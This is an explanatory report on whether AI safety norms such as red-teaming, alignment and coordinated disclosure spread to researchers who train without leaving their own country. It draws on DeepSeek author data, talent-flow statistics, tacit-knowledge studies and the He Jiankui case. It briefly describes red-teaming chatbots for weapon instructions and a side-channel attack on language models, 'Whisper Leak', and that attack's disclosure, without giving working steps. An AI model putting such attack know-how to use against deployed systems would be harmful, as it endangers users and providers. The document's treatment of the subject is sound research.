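# Whether AI safety norms cross borders when researchers train in one country

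## What safety norms are and how they could travel

AI safety is research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their makers did not intend. Its norms are practitioners' shared expectations about how responsible researchers and companies work, including which dangers they take seriously, what they test before releasing a system, and whom they tell when they find a fault. Most of these norms took shape in a small circle of American and British companies, universities and nonprofit organisations, but much leading AI research now happens elsewhere. At DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models compete with American ones, more than half of the research staff as of early 2025 had never studied or worked abroad. The question is whether such home-trained researchers, meaning those with no recorded study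 or work outside their own country, adopt safety norms that developed elsewhere, and how.

### What counts as a norm

The most developed vocabulary for norms comes from political scientists who study how states came to condemn slavery or land mines. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The word "appropriate" distinguishes a norm from a mere regularity, because breaching a norm draws disapproval. Nearly every large AI lab trains its models on graphics chips, for example, but that is only a regularity, since nobody thinks less of a lab that uses something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* similarly describes norms as a group's rules, backed by social sanctions, about what is allowed, required or forbidden.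 For AI safety, a workable definition is a shared expectation in a profession about how its members ought to act, which approval and disapproval sustain alongside any written rules.

Nobody can create a norm by announcing one. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, gives the example of commercial cyber-espionage. The United States condemned it for some time without much effect, and a norm against it began to form only when China, Britain and other large economies signed on. Finnemore also separates norms from principles. "AI should benefit humanity" is a principle because it leaves open who must do what. "Before releasing a new model, a developer checks whether it helps people make biological weapons" could be a norm because it assigns a duty to developers. Principles are often easier for governments to agree on because they don't assign such duties.

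Her other point, which matters more for researchers who train at home, is that people feel pressure to follow a norm when it belongs to a group they identify with. Western states, she notes, feel more pressure from a United Nations expert group than from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc that includes China and Russia. A researcher in Beijing or Bangalore might likewise know exactly what colleagues in San Francisco expect but feel little pressure to comply, because they see those expectations as another group's norms.

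Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in the way people justify departing from it. When American officials explained why they still needed land mines in Korea, they showed that they recognised a norm against using them. A lab's apology for a late safety report is the same kind of evidence. Silence is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that there is no norm or that people take it completely for granted.

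### A concept, a habit and a rule of conduct

"Safety norms" covers several kinds of things. Alignment, for example, is the concept of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, though whose intentions and values should count is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, reflects this dispute in its definition, which says the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Alignment becomes a norm only when colleagues expect a developer to treat it as the developer's own problem and think worse of one that doesn't. Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish norms that constrain behaviour from norms that create new categories of actor and action. Alignment is closer to the second kind, because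 the job of "alignment researcher" could not exist without the concept.

Red-teaming is the habit of deliberately attacking or probing one's own system to find harmful behaviour before others do. Testers might, for example, try to get a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon. The developer records which inputs work, retrains the model or adds a filter, and the testers try again. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to test classified computer systems. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had a military or security background. Less than a year later,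 the term had spread to the AI profession, and DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held until then.

Safety evaluations, which are closely related to red-teaming, test whether a model can do dangerous things or tends to behave dangerously. They usually have set tasks and a score, which lets developers compare models, while red-teaming is an open-ended search for problems. Large labs generally do both, and in practice the two overlap.

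Coordinated disclosure is a rule of conduct under which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it, then publishes after a set time. A guide by Householder for the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh that handles reports of software flaws, reduces the process to asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. Many people call this "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises against the term because vendors think it irresponsible to publish before a fix exists, while finders think it irresponsible for vendors to take so long to fix a flaw.

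*Whisper Leak* (2025) is an example of the rule applied to AI. It describes a side-channel attack on language models, which exploits traces a system gives off as it runs. The researchers privately notified 28 model providers starting in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. By October, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had put fixes in place. Other providers declined, and several never answered despite repeated attempts.

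These differences affect how easily each norm could travel. The idea of alignment can be explained in a paragraph, so readers anywhere can learn it, though they may differ on whose values count. Red-teaming involves tacit knowledge, which practitioners cannot fully write down and others learn by working beside them. Coordinated disclosure depends on the company's response, so even someone who finds a flaw and knows the rule perfectly cannot complete the process if the company does not reply.

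The details of a norm also change. Anthropic has worked to a 90-day deadline for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the target for reports sent from 1 January 2027 to 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, or less if a fix comes out sooner. The volume of reports is also new. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws. Someone who learned the norm from a text a year or two old would understand the principle but not know the current deadlines.

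### Two things called disclosure

People also say that a company "discloses" when it publishes the results of its own safety tests, usually in a system card, a document that comes out with a model and reports its tests, limits and safeguards. This norm is separate from the one for outsiders' reports of flaws, which go to the company privately before the public learns of them. With a system card, the company informs the public directly, and it chooses when to publish and which dangers to look for.

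A lab can be good at publishing test results and bad at handling flaw reports, or the reverse. It might publish two hundred pages of results but give outsiders no address for reporting flaws, or it might answer every report within a day and publish no results. The number of system cards published in a country is therefore no guide to how its labs treat flaw reports.

Flaw reporting also depends on agreement about what a flaw is. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition is sensible, but it makes a flaw depend on whose policy applies, so one developer may intend behaviour that another would rush to fix.

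### Knowing, declaring, doing

People can partly adopt a norm. They may know of it, their institutions may commit to it, and their daily work may follow it, but each of these can easily happen without the others.

A lab can understand safety norms and publicly commit to them without following them. Imagine a lab called Halden AI. All sixty of its researchers can explain red-teaming, and a few reproduced published attacks as students. The company has signed an international pledge. It has also published a lab safety framework, a written policy on which risks it tests for, what results trigger safeguards and when it would hold a model back. In the framework, Halden promises two weeks of red-teaming before every release. Then a competitor launches early, and Halden gives its two testers a weekend. They run an old list of English prompts on a model that most customers will use in another language.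 They find eleven failures and enter them in a spreadsheet that no engineer opens before launch.

Cases of the gap between endorsing a norm and following it are easy to find. Majumdar and colleagues worry that red-teaming becomes a performance when nobody tracks the findings, fixes the faults and checks the fixes, and they note that most testing still happens in English. Finnemore points to Saudi Arabia, which has signed the United Nations convention against discrimination towards women. In AI, declarations are the easiest thing to count. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most such efforts are voluntary. We cannot tell from that count alone how anyone spent the weeks before a launch.

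Norms can also fail to spread where no national border is involved. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, checked 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024, against the customs of computer security. Coordinated disclosure, which security researchers treat as standard and even prestigious, had not caught on widely, even though the two fields share a good deal of technical background. The count probably understates how often researchers disclose flaws, since it would miss a team that warned a company but did not mention it in the paper. Longpre and colleagues likewise found that many AI flaw researchers, though close to the companies concerned, were unaware of existing reporting routes, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. If home-trained researchers in China or India turn out not to report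 flaws, the fair comparison is with what researchers in Boston actually do, which is well short of the ideal.

The levels also don't have to come in order. A lab may test carefully without saying so publicly, and an outsider who looks only at public commitments will then rate it too low.

### Where the norms came from

Ideas about alignment and dangerous capabilities developed among people, many of whom knew one another, at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco and DeepMind in London, universities such as Berkeley and Oxford, and a handful of nonprofits. Governments got involved later, most visibly at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says that American researchers without foreign co-authors do a large majority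 of AI safety research, but the data it presents cover only papers with an American author, so they cannot establish the worldwide share. In those papers, the Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors were British until 2017 and have been Chinese since then.

The AI field deliberately borrowed flaw reporting from computer security, where CERT/CC has coordinated reports since 1988. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a process by which model developers warn one another of significant risks, and cites the security procedure as the precedent. Red-teaming also came from security, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that the AI version is best understood as a specialised form of the security practice. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 of the most prominent AI reporting systems and found that the only AI developers operating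 any of them were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of them American.

### Channels across a border

Finnemore and Sikkink describe the spread of a norm in stages. Advocates first persuade a few early adopters. Past a tipping point, at around a third of all states in the cases they review, others join quickly because they want to belong or to look respectable, and eventually people stop debating the norm. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to accept votes for women, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. These numbers describe states, so they do not carry over to companies and professions. Finnemore and Sikkink also observe that domestic institutions and beliefs filter foreign norms, most strongly when a norm is new. This probably applies to AI safety norms, which are still young.

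Safety norms could travel through six obvious channels: people, papers and code, meetings, teaching, law and customers. A returnee, someone who went home after studying or working abroad, may bring habits back. Foreign companies also sometimes open labs in a researcher's own country. Microsoft founded a research institute in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later started the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Papers and code can spread without anyone moving, since anybody can download a published attack and run it. Meetings range from large conferences to small expert gatherings such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which issue joint statements.

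Teaching might reach the most people. Finnemore and Sikkink stress that professional training passes on values along with technique, as when medical schools teach doctors to put life first. In principle, a teacher who has never been abroad could pass on AI safety norms in the same way. Law can turn a custom into a duty, although its effect depends on the domestic legal system. Customers can also demand that suppliers follow a norm. Finnemore notes that firms adopted a voluntary American cybersecurity framework partly to win trust in their supply chains. Similarly, a European bank could ask a Chinese supplier for its red-teaming results.

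The four main views of which channels matter make different predictions about home-trained researchers. If norms travel with people, researchers who have never worked beside a practitioner should lag behind returnees, especially in what they do. If norms travel through open texts, place of training should matter little once researchers can read the papers and run the code. If norms depend on conditions at home (law, markets and the behaviour of the models themselves), returnees and home-trained researchers in the same country should act much alike. If local actors reshape norms on arrival, the same terms should appear everywhere but refer to practices that the terms' American and British originators might not recognise.

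## How far research training has become national

Each of the four views assumes that many leading researchers now train and work without leaving their own country. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China", but the most detailed data on DeepSeek support a weaker claim. A little over half of its authors have no recorded affiliation outside China, and the share is only about a third among those who worked on all of its main papers.

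### DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the 223 people named on five papers that DeepSeek released between January 2024 and February 2025. They traced each person's career through the institutions listed in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications. They found profiles for 211 people and institutions for 201. Of the 201 people with listed institutions, 111 (55.2%) had only Chinese affiliations in their records, and 49 had at least one American affiliation. For 31 of those 49, the records showed just one year in the United States.

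In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published Johnston and Zegart's update to their study. It adds DeepSeek's papers on its V3.2 and V4 models, bringing the total to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had always been at Chinese institutions, and 80 had an American affiliation. Johnston and Zegart write that most of their earlier findings have sharpened, but the home-trained share fell by 1.7 percentage points, as the pool of authors with known affiliations grew by 34 home-trained people and 36 others. The fall is too small to show that DeepSeek is becoming more international, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek is becoming less so.

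The missing records matter more than this small fall, because nearly a quarter of the 356 authors have no known affiliation. The home-trained share would be 65% if all of them trained at home and 41% if none did. In the 2025 data, the ten people who had a profile but no institution had published very little, and Zegart and Johnston took them to be junior. Junior staff have had less time to go abroad, so the true share may well be above 53.5%. But some of these authors are not researchers. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 148 people in research and engineering, but also 30 in data annotation and 17 in business and compliance, who probably had less reason to study abroad.

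Zegart and Johnston call the 31 people who appear on all seven DeepSeek papers the Key Team. In the 2026 update, only ten of them are home-trained. A year earlier, when there were five papers, the Key Team also had 31 members, and 14 of the 28 with known affiliations had never been abroad. Anyone on all seven papers must also be on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people. If they are, four of them stopped counting as home-trained while still publishing with DeepSeek. They may have acquired foreign affiliations, but it seems more likely that OpenAlex revised its records.

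### What affiliation records miss

Matching papers to people is difficult because many Chinese researchers share a name once it is written in Roman letters. OpenAlex links DeepSeek's authors to American institutions that include Boston Children's Hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and ORCID, the organisation that issues identification numbers to researchers. Some of these links may be real, but several look like two people merged into one. Such errors make home-trained researchers appear to have studied or worked abroad, which understates the home-trained share. The data may also overstate that share, because a foreign master's degree or a summer in a foreign lab doesn't appear if it produced no paper.

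The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) reports that none of the core contributors to R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, held a degree from outside China. But Zegart and Johnston list foreign affiliations for at least four of those contributors, including Carnegie Mellon University for Qihao Zhu and the University of Michigan for Zhihong Shao. Both accounts can be right if these researchers visited without taking a degree. This matters for safety norms because a visiting student might pick up a lab's habits in a few months.

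The DeepSeek data are least informative about whether researchers who go abroad come back. In the 2026 update, 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, but the sample included only people who had written a paper for a Chinese company. It would exclude someone who left Tsinghua University for a doctorate at Stanford and then spent a career at Google. Thirteen had spent five or more years in the United States, and the length of their stay did not predict whether they remained there, but thirteen people are too few to show much about the effect of a long stay.

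In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone back to China and 3 had moved elsewhere. Most new graduates also stay. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, reports that 89.9% of 2024 computer science doctoral graduates on temporary visas remained in the country.

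Few of the 100 returned, but those who did took influential jobs. Two founded companies, two took senior roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. A lab full of researchers trained in China may therefore be led by a returnee.

### Where top researchers study and work

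The best evidence beyond a single company comes from NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank, sampled authors of papers accepted in 2019 and 2022 and used the country of each author's first degree as a proxy for origin. It published the 2022 results in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The Economist applied the same method to almost 4,000 authors of 600 papers from the December 2025 conference. The table combines both sets of figures with some that Sheehan and Zhuang give for the earlier years.

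| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| With a Chinese first degree: share who stayed in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| Chinese with a foreign graduate degree: share back in China | 12% | no figure | 28% |

The change since 2019 is large, and most of it happened by 2022. The fourth row comes closest to measuring home training, but it doesn't show where people did their graduate work. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, which draws on the same analysis, reports that around three-fifths of Chinese graduates continued their studies in China. Half of all authors at the 2025 conference had a Chinese first degree, so very roughly three in ten had done both their first degree and their further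 study in China. Some of them will have spent time abroad as visitors, so the home-trained share by this report's definition is lower.

The conference sample may overstate the shift. The Economist notes that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while America's leading researchers increasingly work in secretive labs. A Tsinghua graduate who joins OpenAI and stops publishing drops out of the sample, which raises the apparent share of Chinese graduates who stay in China.

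The 28% return rate and Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that only ten in 100 went back cover different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang followed researchers who were already at an American institution in 2019, whereas The Economist's figure covers every Chinese author with a foreign graduate degree, including recent graduates and people who studied outside the United States. Most established researchers stayed, while newer ones seem more willing to go home.

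Author-by-author counts like the one for DeepSeek are hard to find for Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot or Tencent. Public information is mainly about their leaders, and suggests that foreign experience is common among them. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, for instance, came from OpenAI, according to KrASIA. DeepSeek's 53.5% therefore may not hold for the Chinese industry as a whole.

### Other countries, and Americans in China

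Other countries besides China are also keeping more of their researchers. MacroPolo found that 42% of top researchers worked outside their home country in 2022, down from 55% in 2019. Nearly all the Indian researchers in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, but by 2022 one-fifth were working in India. Britain, South Korea and continental Europe also became slightly more popular places to work.

These countries still have far fewer researchers than China or the United States. In The Economist's count of lead authors at the 2025 conference, China had 2,152 and the United States 1,810. South Korea had 244, Britain 230, Germany 210, Singapore 157, France 103 and Japan 76. India had 28, the same number as the United Arab Emirates. All of these figures are based on where people work, so they don't distinguish a researcher in Seoul with a Korean doctorate from a colleague who returned with one from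 Stanford. The share of researchers trained at home therefore remains unknown in most countries.

The trackers also can't reliably show how many American researchers train in China, because they assign origin by first degree. An American who took a first degree at Tsinghua would count as Chinese. Zegart and Johnston found 11 DeepSeek authors whose records begin in the United States and end in China, but a first affiliation doesn't establish nationality, and these could easily be Chinese students who published their first paper in America. The limited evidence available suggests that few Americans go. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

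Most American-born researchers therefore probably trained in their home country too. Unlike Chinese researchers who trained at home, they did so where many of the safety norms began. They also have more colleagues from other countries. In 2025, about 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, the same share as had one from the United States.

### Why fewer people leave

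American restrictions on Chinese researchers tightened from 2018, when the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. According to The Wire China, the programme, which ended in 2022, mainly hit scholars of Chinese heritage. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of the high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers in this period collapsed. They also cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the American government. The effects outlasted the programme, and in 2026 a professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University.

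Visa rules add a formal barrier. Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in 2020, restricts student and exchange visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Students from Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and other strong engineering schools have since been refused visas, according to *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Universities have sometimes gone further under political pressure. The Economist reports that Purdue University in Indiana withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China.

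Still, these barriers can't explain most of the shift. According to 虎嗅网, the number of Chinese graduate students in the United States fell 17%, from about 137,000 in 2019–20 to 114,000 in 2025–26. Departures would have had to fall by about three-quarters to account for the whole rise, from a third to 68%, in the share of Chinese graduates who stay. The student figures cover every subject, and the number in AI may have fallen faster, but the gap is so wide that growth in China must account for much of the change.

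Nine of the ten universities that gave the most 2025 NeurIPS authors their first degrees were Chinese. Government recruitment schemes in China, such as the Qiming Plan, offer returning scientists more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year, along with research grants and help with housing. Jobs at the frontier of AI may draw researchers back even more strongly. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that researchers no longer had to go to the United States to do the best AI work, as they had five or ten years earlier. Some returnees complained to The Economist about long hours and fierce competition in China, and some still thought the American research environment was stronger.

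Newer American measures will probably lead more researchers to train in their home countries, and not only those from China. New international enrolment at US universities and colleges fell 15% in the autumn of 2026, according to a survey of 809 institutions reported in The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026). Indian graduate enrolment had already dropped by about 34% in a single year. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed that universities pay $70,000 for each foreign student's first application to the programme that lets graduates work in the country, according to *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026) on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. A federal court has blocked a separate rule that would have limited students' stays to four years. Because a doctorate takes several years, the trackers will not show the full effect until around 2030.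 India, which has relied heavily on foreign graduate schools, could change the most.

China has also begun to restrict who can leave the country. Researchers, founders and executives doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now reportedly need official approval to travel abroad (Nusca, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, 2026). Investment rules that took effect in July 2026 limit companies' ability to send technical staff across borders (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*). In September the government gained broader powers to stop people leaving if it thinks they endanger "industrial or technological security" (quoted in The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

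The travel approvals apply to people who already have jobs, so a student can still apply to Stanford or Oxford. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that some executives' spouses and children now need permission too, and that ambitious researchers may have to decide early in their careers whether to leave. Those who stay and join a leading lab would find it hard to spend even a year abroad. In 2025, most of DeepSeek's US-affiliated authors had only a year of American experience.

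## The view that norms travel with people

Sociologists of science have long argued that researchers learn much of their work by doing it beside someone who already knows how, and that papers convey only part of it. If that is right, the growth of home training matters a good deal for AI safety. The argument goes like this:

1. Much of good safety practice is tacit, so the people who can do it cannot fully write down how.
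2. Tacit knowledge passes between people who work together, or who at least visit and talk.
3. When the whole path from degree to research job lies inside one country, researchers have less of this contact with foreigners.
4. So safety practice will tend to stop at borders, even where safety concepts cross them.

On this view, a student in Hangzhou who has never left China may be able to define red-teaming as well as anyone in San Francisco, but won't be as good at doing it.

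However, the argument's premises are about skill, whereas a norm is an expectation that people feel bound by. A person could learn to red-team very well and still see no reason to do it before a launch. The argument applies to norms only if people who work together pass on a sense of obligation along with the technique, and the evidence for this is much thinner than the evidence about skill.

### The laser that nobody built from papers

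The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, and its best-known demonstration is a study of laser builders by the sociologist Harry Collins. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) argues that all knowledge, however pure, rests partly on unstated rules. For example, a pupil who learns algebra also learns that "x" means the same thing in chalk as in ballpoint, though no teacher gives a lesson on it.

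The TEA laser produces its beam from carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, when nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure. It was cheap, and someone who had built one before could assemble the simplest version in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He asked each for the names of others, then checked for any he had missed by surveying every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and citations. He interviewed the builders at length, and later people at the North American laboratories that had supplied the technique. The laser made a good test case because it was easy to tell whether one worked.

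Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Of the twelve such transfers Collins mapped, four involved somebody moving for a long stay, and the rest relied on visits and telephone calls. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the device. If safety practice works the same way, a lecturer who has read everything about red-teaming but never done any could not teach it.

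The missing knowledge was often mundane. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a builder working from a circuit diagram, who would naturally put a big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up, close to the electrode. Some of the written information hindered builders. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they needed very precise machining, which one group found impossible. Another group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

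Western scientists can be the ones who lag. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that after Russian physicists measured a property of sapphire, no one in the West repeated the result until the summer of 1999, some 20 years later. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to the failure to transfer tacit knowledge.

The laser study has limits, and Collins acknowledges several of them. He calls the field untypical, and probably unusually well suited to his thesis, because the technique was too new for anyone to have learned it as a student. Some of the early papers were also deliberately uninformative, because their authors wanted credit for the invention and had little interest in helping rivals. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, and one American laboratory was trying to build from it when Collins wrote, although its first step was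 to telephone the authors. The study therefore shows that those papers were not enough to build the laser from, but a franker and more detailed manual might have been.

National borders also mattered less than the argument about AI safety requires. The technique crossed the Atlantic repeatedly, while British universities saw one another as competitors and mostly didn't help each other. The one Scottish laboratory learned from Americans who had taken their doctorates in the same group as one of its members. It mattered more whether people knew and trusted each other, and foreign training is only one way that happens.

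### Feynman diagrams in three countries

Personal teaching also helped spread Feynman diagrams, which, unlike lasers, are a purely theoretical tool. *Spreading the Tools of Theory* (2004), by the historians David Kaiser, Kenji Ito and Karl Hall, traces the diagrams through the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union after the Second World War. The diagrams are simple line drawings that help physicists keep track of long calculations about how particles interact. Richard Feynman introduced them in 1948 to an audience that mostly couldn't follow him. They spread in America largely through Freeman Dyson, who had learned them from Feynman in person and taught them to other young physicists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Those physicists then took jobs around the country and taught their own students.

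Japanese physicists had far less contact with the Americans but took up the diagrams quickly. A group in Tokyo under Tomonaga Sin-itiro had already developed an equivalent version of the underlying theory, so its members could understand the papers. Soviet physicists had almost no contact, and they were slower even though they could read American journals. Their delay fits the view that norms and skills travel with people, but it may also have been because many of the best Soviet theorists were working on nuclear weapons in those years.

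The Japanese case suggests that expertise at home can partly replace contact. This matters for AI because a Chinese lab that builds frontier models already has most of the technical background that a red-teaming paper assumes. Contact may still affect how people use a tool once they have it. In a later book, *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), Kaiser found that even within the United States, students tended to draw and use the diagrams the way their own teachers did.

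### Is red-teaming like building a laser?

A red-teaming manual can set out the cycle of testing and retraining and supply a thousand inputs to start with. It is harder to write down how to recognise a near miss, or how to judge whether a vague answer about chemistry would help somebody make a weapon. Experienced testers presumably learn this from cases and from colleagues who correct them.

Red-teaming might be even harder than laser-building to learn from a text, because it gives beginners less feedback. A physicist whose laser didn't work knew that something was missing, but a tester who finds no dangerous behaviour can't easily tell whether the model is safe or the testing was poor. A team that learned from a manual could therefore be bad at red-teaming for years without knowing it.

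Software is easier to pass on than a laser, however, because researchers can publish an attack as working code that other people can run. Receiving that code is more like receiving the laser in the post than its circuit diagram. Nobody seems to have studied red teams the way Collins studied laser builders, by asking each one how it learned and whether any managed from documents alone. Without such a study, the most plausible guess is that open-ended red-teaming depends substantially on tacit knowledge and that running a published evaluation mostly doesn't.

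Coordinated disclosure, by contrast, takes very little skill, and anybody can learn the rule from one page. If home-trained researchers do not report flaws, a lack of tacit knowledge would be a poor explanation. They might not know of the rule, or they might not think it applies to them.

### He Jiankui and the limits of training abroad

The best-known case of a foreign-trained scientist breaking a professional norm is that of He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen. In November 2018 the world learned that he had edited the genes of human embryos to try to make the resulting children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. Many scientists thought nobody should do this yet, because the technique could cut DNA in the wrong place and the children could pass the changes to their descendants.

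*The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) describes how He Jiankui, a returnee, moved to the United States in 2007 for a doctorate at Rice University, went on to a research post at Stanford, and set up a laboratory in Shenzhen in 2012 with money from a scheme to bring scientists home. In January 2017 he told a small meeting of gene-editing researchers in California that it would be "extremely irresponsible" to create gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems. Five weeks later he applied for a hospital's ethical approval to do that. Even after the news broke, he insisted that he had met all the criteria in the leading reports. In the terms used earlier, he knew and declared the norm but didn't follow it.

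Returnees could be much more careful on average than home-trained researchers and still include someone like He Jiankui, so one violator doesn't refute the tendency. Measuring it would require knowing how many scientists in each group were in a position to run such an experiment and how many did.

It also matters what he was trained in. At Rice he worked on mathematical models of evolution, and his Stanford adviser, Stephen Quake, was an expert in DNA sequencing. This work did not train him to run clinical trials on people. He came home with sequencing technology and a taste for start-ups, as we would expect if people pick up what those around them do. His company in Shenzhen licensed a technique that Quake had invented. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist who tried to talk him out of the experiment, told Cohen that American laboratories give foreign postdocs no real training in the ethics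 of how their work might be applied. An AI researcher could similarly spend five years in California making models faster without ever working with a red team.

That defence is only partly convincing, because He Jiankui did later meet people who held the norm, and some objected to his face. Disapproval is supposed to sustain a norm, but here it was private, mixed and mostly late. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, spent at least half an hour telling him why the project was wrong, but the trial was already well under way. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello warned him that he was risking the child's health, but also asked not to be kept informed. Quake says he advised against the experiment, but when he heard about the pregnancy he wrote back "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Stanford later reviewed the conduct of Quake, Porteus and Hurlbut and cleared them. A publicist who worked for He Jiankui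 counted about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening, yet the public found out only when a journalist came across the project in a Chinese trial registry.

Chinese scientists publicly condemned the experiment almost at once. Quartz's *More than 100 Chinese scientists have condemned the CRISPR baby experiment as “crazy”* translates an open letter with 122 signatories, of whom 109 gave an address in mainland China or Hong Kong. They called the experiment a blow to the reputation of Chinese science and unfair to the many colleagues who follow ethical guidelines. The letter is good evidence that Chinese biologists regarded the norm as their own. It doesn't show whether scientists trained in China did, because it lists where the signatories worked, not where they had studied, and some were probably returnees. Signing a letter once a scandal is public is also much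 easier than refusing to take part beforehand.

Cheng (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, puts more weight on the setting and describes He Jiankui as an ambitious man in a system that let him trample on ethical limits. If so, where he trained may have mattered less than what Shenzhen allowed.

### Measured effects of foreign study

Studies of larger groups find that time abroad is associated with different behaviour afterwards, although none looks at AI. Spilimbergo (2009), in *Democracy and Foreign Education*, used data on foreign students since the 1950s and found that people educated abroad promote democracy at home, but only if they studied in democracies. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Can You Teach Democracy* summarises a study of national leaders between 1945 and 2015 from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Leaders who had attended any university were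 more likely to make democratic reforms. Only those who had studied in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand were also more likely to adopt other liberal policies, such as judicial reform and human rights protections. These results suggest that people absorb something specific to the place where they study, though students who choose a university in London may already have had liberal leanings.

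Working abroad seems to influence people more than studying abroad, as we would expect if people learn norms on the job. *Returnee directors and corporate fraud* finds less fraud at Chinese companies that have directors with foreign experience, and the link is stronger when the directors have worked overseas. VoxChina's *Returnees and Innovation* reports a similar pattern for patents, with overseas work experience mattering more than overseas education. Patents don't measure ethics, so the fraud result is more relevant here, but honest companies may simply be more eager to hire such directors.

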